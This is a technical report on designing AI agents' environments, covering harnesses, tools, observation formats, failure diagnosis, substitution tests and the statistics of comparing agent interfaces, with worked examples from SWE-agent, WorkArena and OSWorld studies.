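# Designing the environments of AI agents: tools, interfaces and representations

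## What an agent's environment is and which parts of it can be changed

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop until a task ends. On each pass, the program gives the model a description of the task and the available tools, carries out the operations specified in the model's output, and returns the results. The model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout. The agent's environment is everything around the model, including the tools, the instructions, the files it can access, the format of the results and the rules for stopping. All of these can differ from one agent to the next. Environment design means changing them so that the same model gets better results or does less damage. Laboratories also build environments to train models, but this report covers the ones in which agents work.

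### The agent loop

Suppose the owner of a web shop tells a coding agent that the checkout applies a discount twice. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer, handles such a request. Codex CLI sends the model general instructions, a list of tools with their arguments, a note on file permissions and network access, and the name of the current folder before the owner's sentence. The model receives all of this text as tokens, the units (often a word or part of one) that it reads and writes.

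The model's first output is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it is a shell command to print the file pricing.py. The model cannot open the file itself, so the surrounding program, called the harness, runs the command, appends the file's contents to the record so far and sends the whole record back. Information the model receives this way is called an observation. The model's second call is to replace the faulty line, and the harness makes the change and reports it. The third call runs the tests, and the harness returns "12 passed". The model then outputs an ordinary message to the owner instead of another call, which ends the loop.

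The model received only one file and one test report from the shop. If a second script also subtracts the discount and no test covers that script, nothing in the model's input shows this. A more capable model might search further, but only with commands that the harness will run. The record can't grow indefinitely either, because a model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at one time, its context window. Bolin points out that this window has to hold both input and output, so hundreds of tool calls in one turn can fill it. When the record passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. The model can't use what the substitute omits unless the agent reads it again.

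Definitions of the harness differ in borderline cases. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes whatever determines what the model receives, which tools it may call, where state is stored, when checks run and when execution may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four elements: the loop, the tool interface, management of the context window, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. All four must operate during the task, which excludes a program that only scores finished runs. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "environment" only for what lies outside the harness, such as repository files and application records. A wider sense that includes the harness is more useful to a designer, because the model often cannot distinguish the harness from what lies outside it. For example, a file that does not exist and a file that the harness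 withholds can leave the same gap in the model's input.

### The formal picture

The loop has a standard mathematical form. At step t the world is in a state sₜ: every file in the repository, the installed software, the contents of the database. The state is hidden, in that the model never receives it whole. An observation function O produces what the model does receive, oₜ ~ O(· | sₜ), where the tilde allows for chance. The agent takes an action aₜ from an action set A, and a transition rule T gives the next state, sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ). Finally, the policy π turns the record so far into the next action:

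aₜ ~ π(· | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

A language-model agent's policy comes from its weights. An environment designer changes the state, observation function, action set and transition rule, but not the policy.

Much of O and T is harness code. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the world emits a raw signal, the harness converts it into an observation, and a further step selects what enters the model's input. The model's output, in their scheme, is only a proposal until the harness executes it. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) counts parsing, permission checks, tool execution and stopping code as parts of the transition rule. Changing the harness to block a delete command therefore changes T, even though every file in the repository stays the same.

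A designer can change each of the four parts without changing the underlying software. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated household in which the task is to put a clean mug on the desk. Shutting the mug in a drawer before the start changes the initial state. Cutting the description of the room after two sentences changes the observation function. Removing the command that jumps straight to a location shrinks the action set, and blocking the "clean" command while the agent's hands are empty changes the transition rule. These changes make the task harder, to give the agent practice. A designer who wanted to help the agent succeed would make the opposite changes. In both cases the original check for success can stay in place.

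Changing an agent's environment can change its behaviour even when its policy stays fixed, because the policy gives different outputs for different inputs. However, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reports that training under one harness leaves a model with preferences for actions that suit that harness. Results can drop when the frozen weights are moved to a new harness, which would lead a designer comparing the two this way to reject the new one. In the controlled study, the harness that first hurt the model gave the best agent once the model had trained under it. A comparison with fixed weights therefore finds the best environment only for that model as it stands. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues tested four general-purpose harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark.

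### Choosing changes within a budget

*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) gives a general formulation of this kind of design. A designer cannot redesign the agent, perhaps because it is a person or a robot with fixed hardware, but can make limited changes to its environment. The agent's decision is f(θ, e), where θ is the agent's preferences and capabilities and e is the environment. The designer picks a change Δ from an admissible set, and a goal function G(x, Δ) scores the resulting decision x, taking into account the resources the change requires. For example, a website owner may add, remove or move modules within a template so that visitors contribute more. If a visitor is indifferent between several decisions, the designer plans for the worst of them.

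Often the designer does not know θ. Zhang, Chen and Parkes then have the designer experiment: change the environment, watch the decision, strike out every θ that would have produced a different one, and repeat. If there are |I| candidates for θ, the goal's value lies between Gₗ and Gᵤ, and the designer will accept a result within κ of the best, the search ends after at most

⌈log₂⌈(Gᵤ − Gₗ)/κ⌉⌉ + |I|

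rounds. With ten candidates, values from 0 to 100 and a tolerance of 1, that is 7 + 10 = 17.

Sarah Keren, a computer scientist at the Technion, studied the case where the designer and the agent have the same objective. In *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments*, Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2017) look for the sequence of modifications, within a budget, that maximises V*, the expected reward of an agent that acts optimally in the modified environment. Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room. Removing a chair may open a shortcut or give the robot access to a corner where it gets stuck. Adding a high-friction tile makes the robot less likely to slip.

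Keren and colleagues tried the method on six planning domains, with ten small instances of each and a budget of one, two or three changes. Average expected cost fell by 15% to 54%, counting only the instances that the solver finished. A larger budget did not always reduce the cost further. In a domain with delivery trucks, the reduction rose from 28% with one change to 42% with two and 44% with three, but in a block-stacking domain with exploding blocks it was 42% at every budget. They also describe a problem with one of their search methods, which can estimate the value of a change in a simplified room where the planner ignores unwanted outcomes. The estimates are good for the furniture, but the tile appears useless because the robot never slips in the simplified room.

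A toy case with a coding agent shows how the choice works. A program has four files, A to D, and one bug, which is equally likely to be in any of them. Editing the right file repairs it. The harness runs the test at the start and after every edit, and stops the agent after two edits. The policy is fixed: if the latest test output names a file, edit that file; otherwise edit the first file, in alphabetical order, that has had no edit yet. In the original environment the output is just "failed", so the agent edits A, then B, and repairs two bugs out of four. The designer can afford two of these changes:

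- Name the file in which the program crashed. The name is right for bugs in A, C and D, but a bug in B makes the program crash in A. (This changes O.)
- Omit the name of any file that the agent has already edited. (This also changes O.)
- Allow a third edit. (This changes T.)
- Add a search command, which this policy never uses. (This changes A.)

| Changes made | Bugs repaired, out of 4 |
| --- | --- |
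| None | 2 |
| Search command | 2 |
| Omit edited files | 2 |
| Third edit | 3 |
| Name crash file | 3 |
| Third edit + omit edited files | 3 |
| Name crash file + third edit | 3 |
| Name crash file + omit edited files | 4 |

Adding the search command to any other change does not alter that change's result. The two changes that do best alone work poorly together. With both in place, the agent edits A three times when the bug is in B. The best pair includes a change that doesn't help on its own, because it matters only once the output names files. A designer who tested changes one at a time and kept the most successful ones would miss this pair.

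Eleven designs are easy to check, but twenty candidate changes with a budget of three give 1,351 designs, and each needs repeated runs because a language model's output varies. *Better Environments for Better AI*, Keren's 2023 summary of her research, puts this difficulty at the centre of the field: the space of designs is very large, and estimating the effect of even one change can require substantial resources.

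Two assumptions in the older work fail for language models. The first, made by Keren and colleagues, is that the agent is optimal. An extra tool never hurts an optimal agent, which can leave it unused, but it can hurt a language model, because the tool's description takes up part of the context window and the model may call the tool at the wrong moment. V*, which a planner can compute, must therefore be replaced by the value of one particular policy, which people can only estimate by running it. The second assumption is that the agent already perceives everything relevant to its decision. Under full observability, naming the crash file would not help, since the agent would already know where the bug was. Keren's 2023 summary, however, does include changes to the information that agents receive.

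Designers can also change an environment for reasons other than raising the agent's score. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) uses the same kind of search to reduce the harm an agent does while pursuing its goal. The reasoning is that users can often rearrange the surroundings far more easily than they can correct the agent's model of the world. The method in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) lets the designer optimise any metric and, among equally good designs, selects the one with the fewest changes.

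### Older ideas about surroundings and thought

Biologists and psychologists had developed many of these ideas before language models existed. Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. His best-known example, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), is the tick, which senses only a few signals in a meadow, including the smell of a mammal's skin and its warmth. In the notation above, an Umwelt is roughly O and A together. An engineer can rewrite an agent's Umwelt in an afternoon, whereas a tick's is fixed. An experiment on language models has since used the name "Umwelt engineering".

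Herbert Simon moved the emphasis from perception to behaviour. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is complicated mostly because the beach is, and the rules the ant follows may be simple. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill find a related idea in Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947), which explains how organisations get adequate decisions from people with limited reasoning ability by dividing labour, routing information and setting fixed procedures.

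Agre and Horswill wanted to know what makes activity in familiar places easy. Their term "lifeworld" means an environment together with the customs that people keep up in it. Their clearest case is sterility in a hospital. Staff can't see whether something is sterile, so they rely on its location and wrapping: a tongue depressor in its paper is clean and one in the bin is dirty. Agre and Horswill also wrote a program, Toast, that simulates a short-order cook. In a sample run it makes an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, sets the table and cleans up, all without storing a plan. At each tick it picks an ingredient already in use, looks up the action that advances it (a broken egg needs beating) and checks that the tools are clean. The state of the kitchen serves as its memory. The agent need not remember whether the eggs are broken, they argue, if it can readily perceive the fact,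 if something draws its attention there at a suitable moment, and if it understands what the fact means for the task. A notes file that an agent never opens fails the second condition, because nothing draws the agent's attention to it.

David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found people changing their surroundings to help them think. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994) describes their study of Tetris, a video game in which players rotate falling pieces to fit them together. Players rotated the pieces more than they needed to for placement, because rotating a piece on the screen is faster than rotating it mentally. Kirsh and Maglio called this an epistemic action, which makes a computation easier or more reliable. A pragmatic action, by contrast, brings the player physically closer to the goal. The coding agent also takes an epistemic action when it prints a file before editing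 it, and how much effort this takes depends on the interface.

Donald Norman used the term "cognitive artifact" for a device that holds, displays or operates on information for its user. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, an April 2026 review by Zhou, Chai and colleagues, builds on his account. They describe a shopping list as replacing recall with recognition, which is easier, while leaving the shopper's memory unchanged. They interpret the recent history of agents in the same way. External memory lets the agent look up past events instead of recalling them. Stored skills, which are written procedures for recurring jobs, let it assemble known steps instead of improvising. Protocols, the agreed formats for calling tools and other agents, let it fill in fields instead of guessing the syntax. The harness coordinates all this, and Zhou and colleagues call it the agent's cognitive environment because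 it limits what the agent can know, remember and do, whatever the model's weights contain.

This is a useful way to sort the field, but it is weaker as evidence. The review claims that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changes around the model rather than in it, but it supports this mainly by surveying systems, and it lists evaluation among the open challenges. The shopper in the analogy benefits from a list because people recognize things better than they recall them, but only trials with a particular language model can show whether a given representation is easier for that model. The review is more directly practical about competition for the context window. Stored memories, skill instructions, tool descriptions and the model's own reasoning all share it, so an addition that helps on its own may crowd out something else.

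## Finding out what holds an agent back

Before redesigning an environment, a designer needs to know where runs in the existing one go wrong. The designer runs the agent on a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed model version and settings, and keeps a transcript of each run that includes the exact text the model received at every step. If the model or the tasks changed, a later rise in the score could come from that change rather than the redesign. The designer also needs a second set of tasks to test the redesign, because an interface adapted to the failures on one set will tend to do better on that set.

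### Sorting failures by cause

Suppose the agent in the web shop fixes pricing.py but not the second script that also subtracts the discount. The shop still charges the customer the wrong price, but the remedy depends on why the agent left that script unchanged.

| Cause | What the transcript might show | Perfect version to try instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not see | No observation ever contained the second script | The script's text in the model's input |
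| Could not compute | The model worked out a discounted total itself and got it wrong | The exact total |
| Lost track | The agent read the script early on, then the harness shortened the record | A correct list of what remains to be fixed |
| Could not express the action | The model described the right change, but its edit commands failed | A person who makes the change described |
| Chose badly | The script and its effect were in the input, and the agent stopped anyway | The right next step |

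*OSReward* (2026) uses similar categories for agents that operate computer screens: perception, memory, action, and reasoning and planning. Its annotators put a failure under reasoning and planning only if the agent perceived the screen correctly and its thinking would be at fault even with the full history. Before concluding that an agent chose badly, a designer can likewise check that the model's input at that step contained the necessary facts. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classes missing information as a reasoning failure, since a model that lacks a fact will reason wrongly. That description is accurate, but it can hide a failure that one extra line in an observation would fix. *OSReward* also has a tag for failures the agent did not cause, such as those from software that behaves differently from run to run, and a designer should remove these before counting the rest.

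The label for a failed run should name the earliest mistake that mattered. *Diagnosing with Insights* points out that a single failed step can cause the later problems that people notice. An agent whose edit fails at step 5 may retry until its budget runs out, and someone who read only the end of the transcript would conclude that it needed a larger budget. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a review, reports that even frontier models are still poor at finding the earliest important mistake. It describes one improvement, *AgentRx* (2026), in which a language model writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy, and a judge uses the record of which steps broke them to locate the mistake. People still have to read at least a sample of transcripts.

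*AgentRx* also shows how much the causes of failure vary by domain. Across four domains, with 39 to 45 failed runs in each, misread tool output was the critical failure in 21% to 34% of cases, while invalid tool calls never exceeded 2.2%. Under-specified user requests accounted for a third of the failures in one domain and none in two others. A designer therefore can't assume that their agent's failures will follow the same proportions as another agent's.

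### Substitution tests

Sorting gives a hypothesis about the cause, and a substitution test checks it. The designer replaces one component with a perfect version, leaves everything else alone and runs the same tasks again. The gain is the most that redesigning that component can achieve, as long as the rest of the system stays fixed and the model makes full use of the substitute.

The toy agent from the previous section repaired two of the four bugs in its original environment. If the test output always named the right file, the agent would repair all four, so no redesign of that output can add more than two repairs. Naming the crash file added one repair.

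*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) orders substitutions for planning problems by how much of the work they take over from the model. At first the model does everything itself. Next it gets files to write notes in, and then it writes code that a machine executes. In the final stage, a program supplies the complete and correct enumeration, such as every state that can be reached, and the model only has to draw the conclusion. A control tests whether the model uses this enumeration by altering it slightly, where possible so that it supports the opposite answer, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

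For coding agents, the perfect component is often a piece of information. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) adds one or more of five such pieces to the first prompt. One is the command that runs the project's existing tests, with a list of the tests that must still pass after the repair. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) gives perfect memory to assistants that have to remember a user's preferences and procedures. These assistants answered nearly all direct questions about what they remembered, but they still made errors when they had to call tools or produce documents. Scores on those tasks rose further when the assistants were also told which tools to use, in what order, and where to find the arguments.

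*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) reports substitution tests on three games in which a program can compute the best move. In ListWorld the agent deletes items from a list by their position, and the positions shift after each deletion. In TreeWorld it searches a branching structure for a value, and in GridWorld it crosses a grid with holes. At each turn the researchers could add the next step of an optimal plan, add an exact description of the current state, or replace the earlier history with that description. With Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, adding the plan step generally helped. Adding the state description helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to backtrack, and did little in GridWorld. Deleting the history helped most in ListWorld but lowered success in GridWorld.

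The effect of deleting history also depended on the size of the model. Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models harder tasks, so that all sizes started from similar success rates. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models then improved without the history, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models got worse. A designer who tested only on a small, cheap model could therefore remove text that a larger one uses. The supposedly perfect version is also not a true upper limit for the larger models, because a redesign that kept the history would beat it. The form of the substitute mattered too, as the models did worse when the worked examples in the prompt did not match the format of the feedback.

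More than 60% of the agents' moves in these games were optimal, even in settings where they almost never finished. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes only 36% of its 20-step runs. A problem that appears in very few steps can therefore account for most of the failed runs.

A substitution that brings no gain is harder to interpret. Even a perfect search command would not help the toy agent, which never searches. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) reports a less obvious case, in which an agent without a language model invests in a simulated market that switches between hidden conditions such as boom and crisis. Giving the agent the true condition produced no detectable improvement. The component that uses this information to generate forecasts preserved only 29% of the true difference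 in average returns between boom and crisis. Alzahrani therefore records such a result as unresolved, not as evidence that the replaced component was good enough.

The value of information also depends on the actions available. In the same market, Alzahrani computed how much perfect knowledge of the condition would raise an ideal investor's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility). The gain was 0.07 ± 0.08, consistent with zero, for an investor who could only switch between two fixed portfolios, and 0.28 ± 0.08 for one who could hold a different mix in each condition. Before discarding an observation that seems useless, a designer should check whether the agent's available actions allow it to act on that information.

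### SWE-agent, a worked example from 2024

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, used transcripts to redesign an agent's interface and then measured the effects of its parts. They worked mainly with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from real bug reports in Python projects, in which a run succeeds if all the tests pass afterwards. Their scores are now out of date. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites a recent experiment whose best combination of model and harness solved 97.8% of its attempts on a sample of these tasks, and some later agents use only a plain shell. The example is still useful because Yang and colleagues published so much detail about how they reached their results.

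They read the agent's runs on a few hand-picked development tasks and changed the interface to address the difficulties they found. Several difficulties came from the Linux shell, the text interface for typing commands. Printing a whole file could fill the context window with irrelevant code. To move through a file in portions, the agent had to recalculate line numbers for each command. Changing several lines at once required long, fragile commands. A successful edit produced no output, so the agent needed more commands to find out what it had done. In the table above, these are problems of seeing, computing and expressing an action.

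The new interface had four main parts:

- **A file viewer.** It displays up to 100 numbered lines at a time, with the number of lines above and below. Commands scroll the window or jump to a line.
- **Search commands.** They list all matches in one summary. If there are more than 50, the agent receives no list, only a suggestion to search for something more specific.
- **An editor with a syntax check.** The agent gives a range of lines and the replacement text, and the harness displays the result. If the edit introduces a syntax error, the harness restores the file and returns the error, the rejected version and the original.
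- **A trimmed history.** Observations older than the last five shrink to one line each.

Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of the error message. When the message didn't include the rejected version, the agent repeated the same faulty command more often. The check also makes some edits harder. To remove an argument from a function, the agent must first remove every use of it, or do both in one edit, because otherwise the check reports an undefined name.

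GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks with this interface, 11.0% with a plain shell and a demonstration of a solved task, and 7.3% with the shell alone. The 7-point gain over the shell with a demonstration reflects the whole interface, and only a matched comparison of interfaces could attribute it to the form of the commands. To examine the parts, Yang and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time. These ablations measure how much an existing component contributes, but not how much room is left for improvement, which requires a substitution test.

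| Change to the full interface | Tasks solved | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.0% | |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Editor without syntax check | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Full history | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Search shows matches one by one | 12.0% | −6.0 |
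| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |

One-by-one search, modeled on the search function in editors made for people, did worse than no special search tool (12.0% against 15.7%). In the transcripts, the agent tended to call "next" until it had inspected every match, whereas a person would glance at a few and stop. This could use up the agent's budget or context window, which may explain the worse result.

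Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort 248 of the runs that still failed into nine categories. Incorrect or overly specific solutions made up 52.0%, and loops of failed edits another 23.4%. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own on 87% of a validation set, but that set had only 15 runs, so the true rate of agreement could be from about 60% to 98%. The largest categories also describe the faulty result more than its cause. A wrong solution may come from bad reasoning or from a related file that the agent never opened, and these problems require different changes.

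Yang and colleagues concluded from the lengths of the runs that a larger budget was unlikely to help much. Successful runs had a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21, and 93% of the successful runs finished before using up their budget.

### How large a difference has to be

Some of the gaps in the ablation table are small enough to arise by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a larger population. A score p on n tasks then has a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of

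√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 18% on 300 tasks has a standard error of √(0.18 × 0.82/300) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. If two scores come from separate samples, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For scores of 18% and 15%, this is 3.0 points, the same as the gap that Yang and colleagues measured for the syntax check. Two equally good interfaces would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

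This calculation overstates the uncertainty because both interfaces were tested on the same 300 tasks. Hard tasks lower both scores, so Miller recommends comparing results task by task. If b tasks succeed only with the first interface and c only with the second, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. Tasks with the same result under both interfaces don't add to this error. The agent solved 54 tasks with the syntax check and 45 without it. If adding the check gained nine tasks and lost none, the standard error would be 1.0 point and the gap would be convincing. If it gained 24 tasks and lost 15, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the same gap could easily be luck. The totals are the same in both cases, so experimenters should publish the result for each task.

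*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for when only total scores are available. Over many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of a single score. That is about 2.2 points here, so a gap must be roughly 4.3 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Of the eight changes, only the edit command, one-by-one search and the whole-file viewer reach that threshold. The 3.7-point gap between one-by-one search and no search tool does not, so the claim that one-by-one search did active harm rests partly on the behaviour in the transcripts.

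Part of the noise comes from the agent itself, which solves different tasks on different runs. Yang and colleagues ran the full interface six times. The agent solved between 52 and 56 tasks each time, but across the six runs it solved 98 different tasks. Their success rates for one and two attempts (17.9% and 23.9%) imply that two identical runs disagree on about 12% of tasks, or 36 out of 300. This alone gives a paired standard error of 2.0 points. Averaging several runs of each interface reduces this part of the noise, which Wang finds is usually the larger part in paired comparisons. Reducing the rest requires more tasks.

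Later experiments found the same problem with newer models. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which should make its output repeatable, did not remove the variation. By their calculation, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report it, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole set, and a 1-point gain about 36.

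A single task needs even more repetition. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Comparisons based on three runs each put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that it would take about 39 to 113 runs of each agent to reliably rank agents that differ as much as these did. Three attempts were enough, however, to get a better program by keeping the best one that obeyed the rules. A designer choosing between two interfaces therefore needs many more runs than someone who only needs one good result.

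## Choosing what the agent is shown

If a transcript shows that the agent never received a fact it needed, the designer has to change what the agent is shown. For software made for people, the first decision is how to turn a page or screen into model input. Suppose the agent has corrected the web shop's discount and now opens the checkout page to check the total. The harness can send the model a screenshot of the page, a list of its buttons and fields, or its source code.

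### Screenshots, accessibility trees and HTML

A screenshot preserves colour, position and the contents of pictures. It omits anything outside the window, and to press "Pay" the model has to output the coordinates of a point inside the button. An accessibility tree is a structured text description of the elements on the screen, which browsers and operating systems produce for screen readers. It lists each element's role and name, such as a button called "Pay", and agent harnesses often add an identifier that the model can use in its next action. HTML, the source code of the page, contains the full structure of the document. If the harness includes the style rules, it also specifies where elements go and which lie on top, but the model has to work out from those rules how the page looks.

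*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of these observations on WorkArena, a set of office tasks such as ordering items and filling in forms on a business platform. The table gives the average lengths for GPT-5.1. The screenshot figure is the difference between the averages with and without a screenshot.

| Observation | Contains | Omits | Tokens per step |
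| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot | Appearance and position of everything in view | Content outside the window, identifiers, sometimes fine detail | about 730 |
| Accessibility tree | Roles, names and identifiers of elements | Most of the layout, including which element covers another | 6,720 |
| Tree and screenshot | Both of the above | An explicit link between each element and its place in the picture | 7,446 |
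| HTML with style rules | Document structure, identifiers, layout rules | The finished appearance, the contents of pictures | 56,653 |

Designers have usually preferred the shorter forms. Early models could not take in a whole page of HTML, which on WorkArena can run to 500,000 tokens, and irrelevant text can impede a model's reasoning. Enomoto and colleagues tested whether the preference still makes sense. They ran 15 model settings on 330 tasks (33 types, ten versions of each), with at most 15 steps per task. Some settings differed only in how much reasoning the model could write before acting. These are ten of the 15 results, as percentages of tasks solved:

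| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.1, less reasoning | 49.1 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, more reasoning | 45.5 | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, less reasoning | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| o3-mini | 39.7 | 32.1 | no image input |
| gpt-oss-120b, more reasoning | 46.7 | 38.8 | no image input |
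| gpt-oss-20b, more reasoning | 46.4 | 27.6 | no image input |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2 | 3.6 | no image input |

Three of the four commercial models did better with HTML, and the two tested at both reasoning levels gained more from it when they could reason for longer. Most of the open-weight models did worse with it. With 330 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so by the rule of thumb in the previous section, a gap has to reach roughly 5.5 points to count. The gains from HTML are that large, but most of the gains from adding a screenshot are not. Tasks of the same type also resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

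Enomoto and colleagues attribute the split to capability, treating the commercial models as the more capable ones. General capability can't fully explain it, however. With the tree, gpt-oss-20b did as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet with HTML it lost 19 points while Gemini gained 11. The two models may differ mainly in how well they handle long inputs. A designer therefore can't tell from a model's score with the tree whether the model would benefit from HTML.

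The difference could also have come from the format of the text, because in the main experiment the tree showed nesting with indentation and the HTML showed it with tags. Enomoto and colleagues repeated some runs with both observations in the same format. With tags in both, GPT-5.1 still did 13.3 points better with HTML, and gpt-oss-120b still did 11.2 points worse. With indentation in both, Gemini's advantage from HTML shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7, which could be chance, and gpt-oss-20b's loss grew to 31.5 points. The direction of the effect never changed, but the format clearly affected its size.

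The gains came from a few kinds of task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, filtering lists accounted for 11.8 of the 14.6 points, or about 39 more solved tasks out of 60. Sorting lists and reading charts also improved for most models, whereas filling in forms got worse for nearly all of them. (For two Qwen models the published breakdown doesn't add up to the published totals, so those rows are best ignored.)

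Enomoto and colleagues also counted actions that the browser could not carry out. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini with little reasoning much more often gave an identifier that did not exist on the page, but Gemini with more reasoning did not. Failed clicks on elements covered by something else became rarer with HTML for every model they examined. They suggest that the stronger models inferred what was covered from z-index, a style property in the HTML that sets the stacking order of elements.

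Desktop agents can also make mistakes when they aren't shown the stacking order. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on a flight-booking site where a privacy dialog blocks the page behind it. The accessibility tree listed the dialog and the booking form at the same level, so the agent kept trying to use the form. With a screenshot, the agent recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps.

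Their program rewrites the tree in three stages. It first separates dialogs from the background by looking for elements that are new on an otherwise unchanged screen or that contain words such as "cookie". Then it merges duplicates, drops irrelevant elements such as those outside the window, shortens long paragraphs and replaces each element's corner and size with its centre point. Finally, it groups the elements into regions, such as an application launcher. With the rewritten tree, the agent first tried to close the dialog, then switched on the required options, confirmed them and went on to the booking.

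Takeshita and colleagues tested this with one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 358 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop applications. They counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. The rewritten tree used 22% of the tokens, and the model solved 18 more tasks, raising its success rate from 15.6% to 20.7%. That gain is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. With screenshots alone, the model solved 7.0% of the tasks.

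No single stage produced the improvement on its own. With only redundancy removed, the agent solved 15.6% of tasks, the same as with the original tree. With only dialog detection or only grouping, it solved 13.4%. A rival method, in which a small model picks out the relevant lines of the tree, reached 15.1%. Shortening the tree therefore saved tokens without helping the agent solve more tasks. The dialog case shows one way the method can help, but how much this contributed to the total is unknown. The stages may work only in combination, like the pair of changes in the toy example with four files. Many of the rules are also specific to the applications in the benchmark, so other software would need new ones.

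Some agents improved with eight times as much text and another with a fifth as much, but both changes added stacking order to an observation that lacked it. HTML includes it along with some 50,000 other tokens, whereas the rewritten tree marks the dialog in a few words. Adding stacking order to a tree might give a strong model part of the benefit of HTML with far fewer tokens, but neither group tried this.

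*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compared screenshots with trees on 135 hospital administration tasks, such as asking an insurer to authorise a treatment. The agents worked in simulations of a patient record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. They generally completed more tasks with trees, especially when the prompt also explained how to navigate the portals. The setup favoured trees in two ways. Agents with trees selected a button by its identifier, while agents with screenshots had to give coordinates, so they differed in how they could act as well as in what they were shown. The simulated portals also gave elements clean, stable identifiers, which Bedi and colleagues note real portals don't typically expose.

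Results with screenshots also depend heavily on the harness. Working from screenshots, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 20 of the 135 tasks in the benchmark's standard harness and 49 with Anthropic's own computer-use tool. A designer who gets poor results should check how the harness handles clicks and images before giving up on screenshots.

Designers must also decide how many earlier observations to keep. Enomoto and colleagues compared showing the current tree alone with adding earlier ones. Adding nine past trees raised the input for GPT-5.1 from 6,720 tokens to 39,011, while adding only the changes between steps raised it to 13,670. GPT-5.1 with more reasoning solved 58.8% of tasks with either form of history and 55.8% without any. Across nine model settings and three kinds of history, some history beat none in 26 of 27 comparisons, although most of the gaps were small. SWE-agent did better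 with its last five observations than with all of them, so the right amount is probably somewhere between none and all.

### Zooming in

A model may also miss a detail that is in full view. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, divides an image into small squares and converts each one into a token. To limit the number of tokens, the software usually shrinks (downsamples) large images first.

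Suppose the checkout page fills a screen of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, and the digits of the total are 20 pixels high with strokes 2 pixels wide. A model such as Qwen2.5-VL, which uses one token per 28 × 28 pixels, would need about 10,600 tokens for the whole image. The software shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, 960 × 540 pixels, which takes about 660 tokens. The digits are now 5 pixels high with strokes half a pixel wide, which blend into the background, so an 8 may look like a 3.

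With a crop tool, the model can view part of the original image. A region of 480 × 270 pixels around the total takes about 165 tokens, and its digits are 20 pixels high again. In the shrunken image, the same region was about 120 × 68 pixels and took about 10 tokens.

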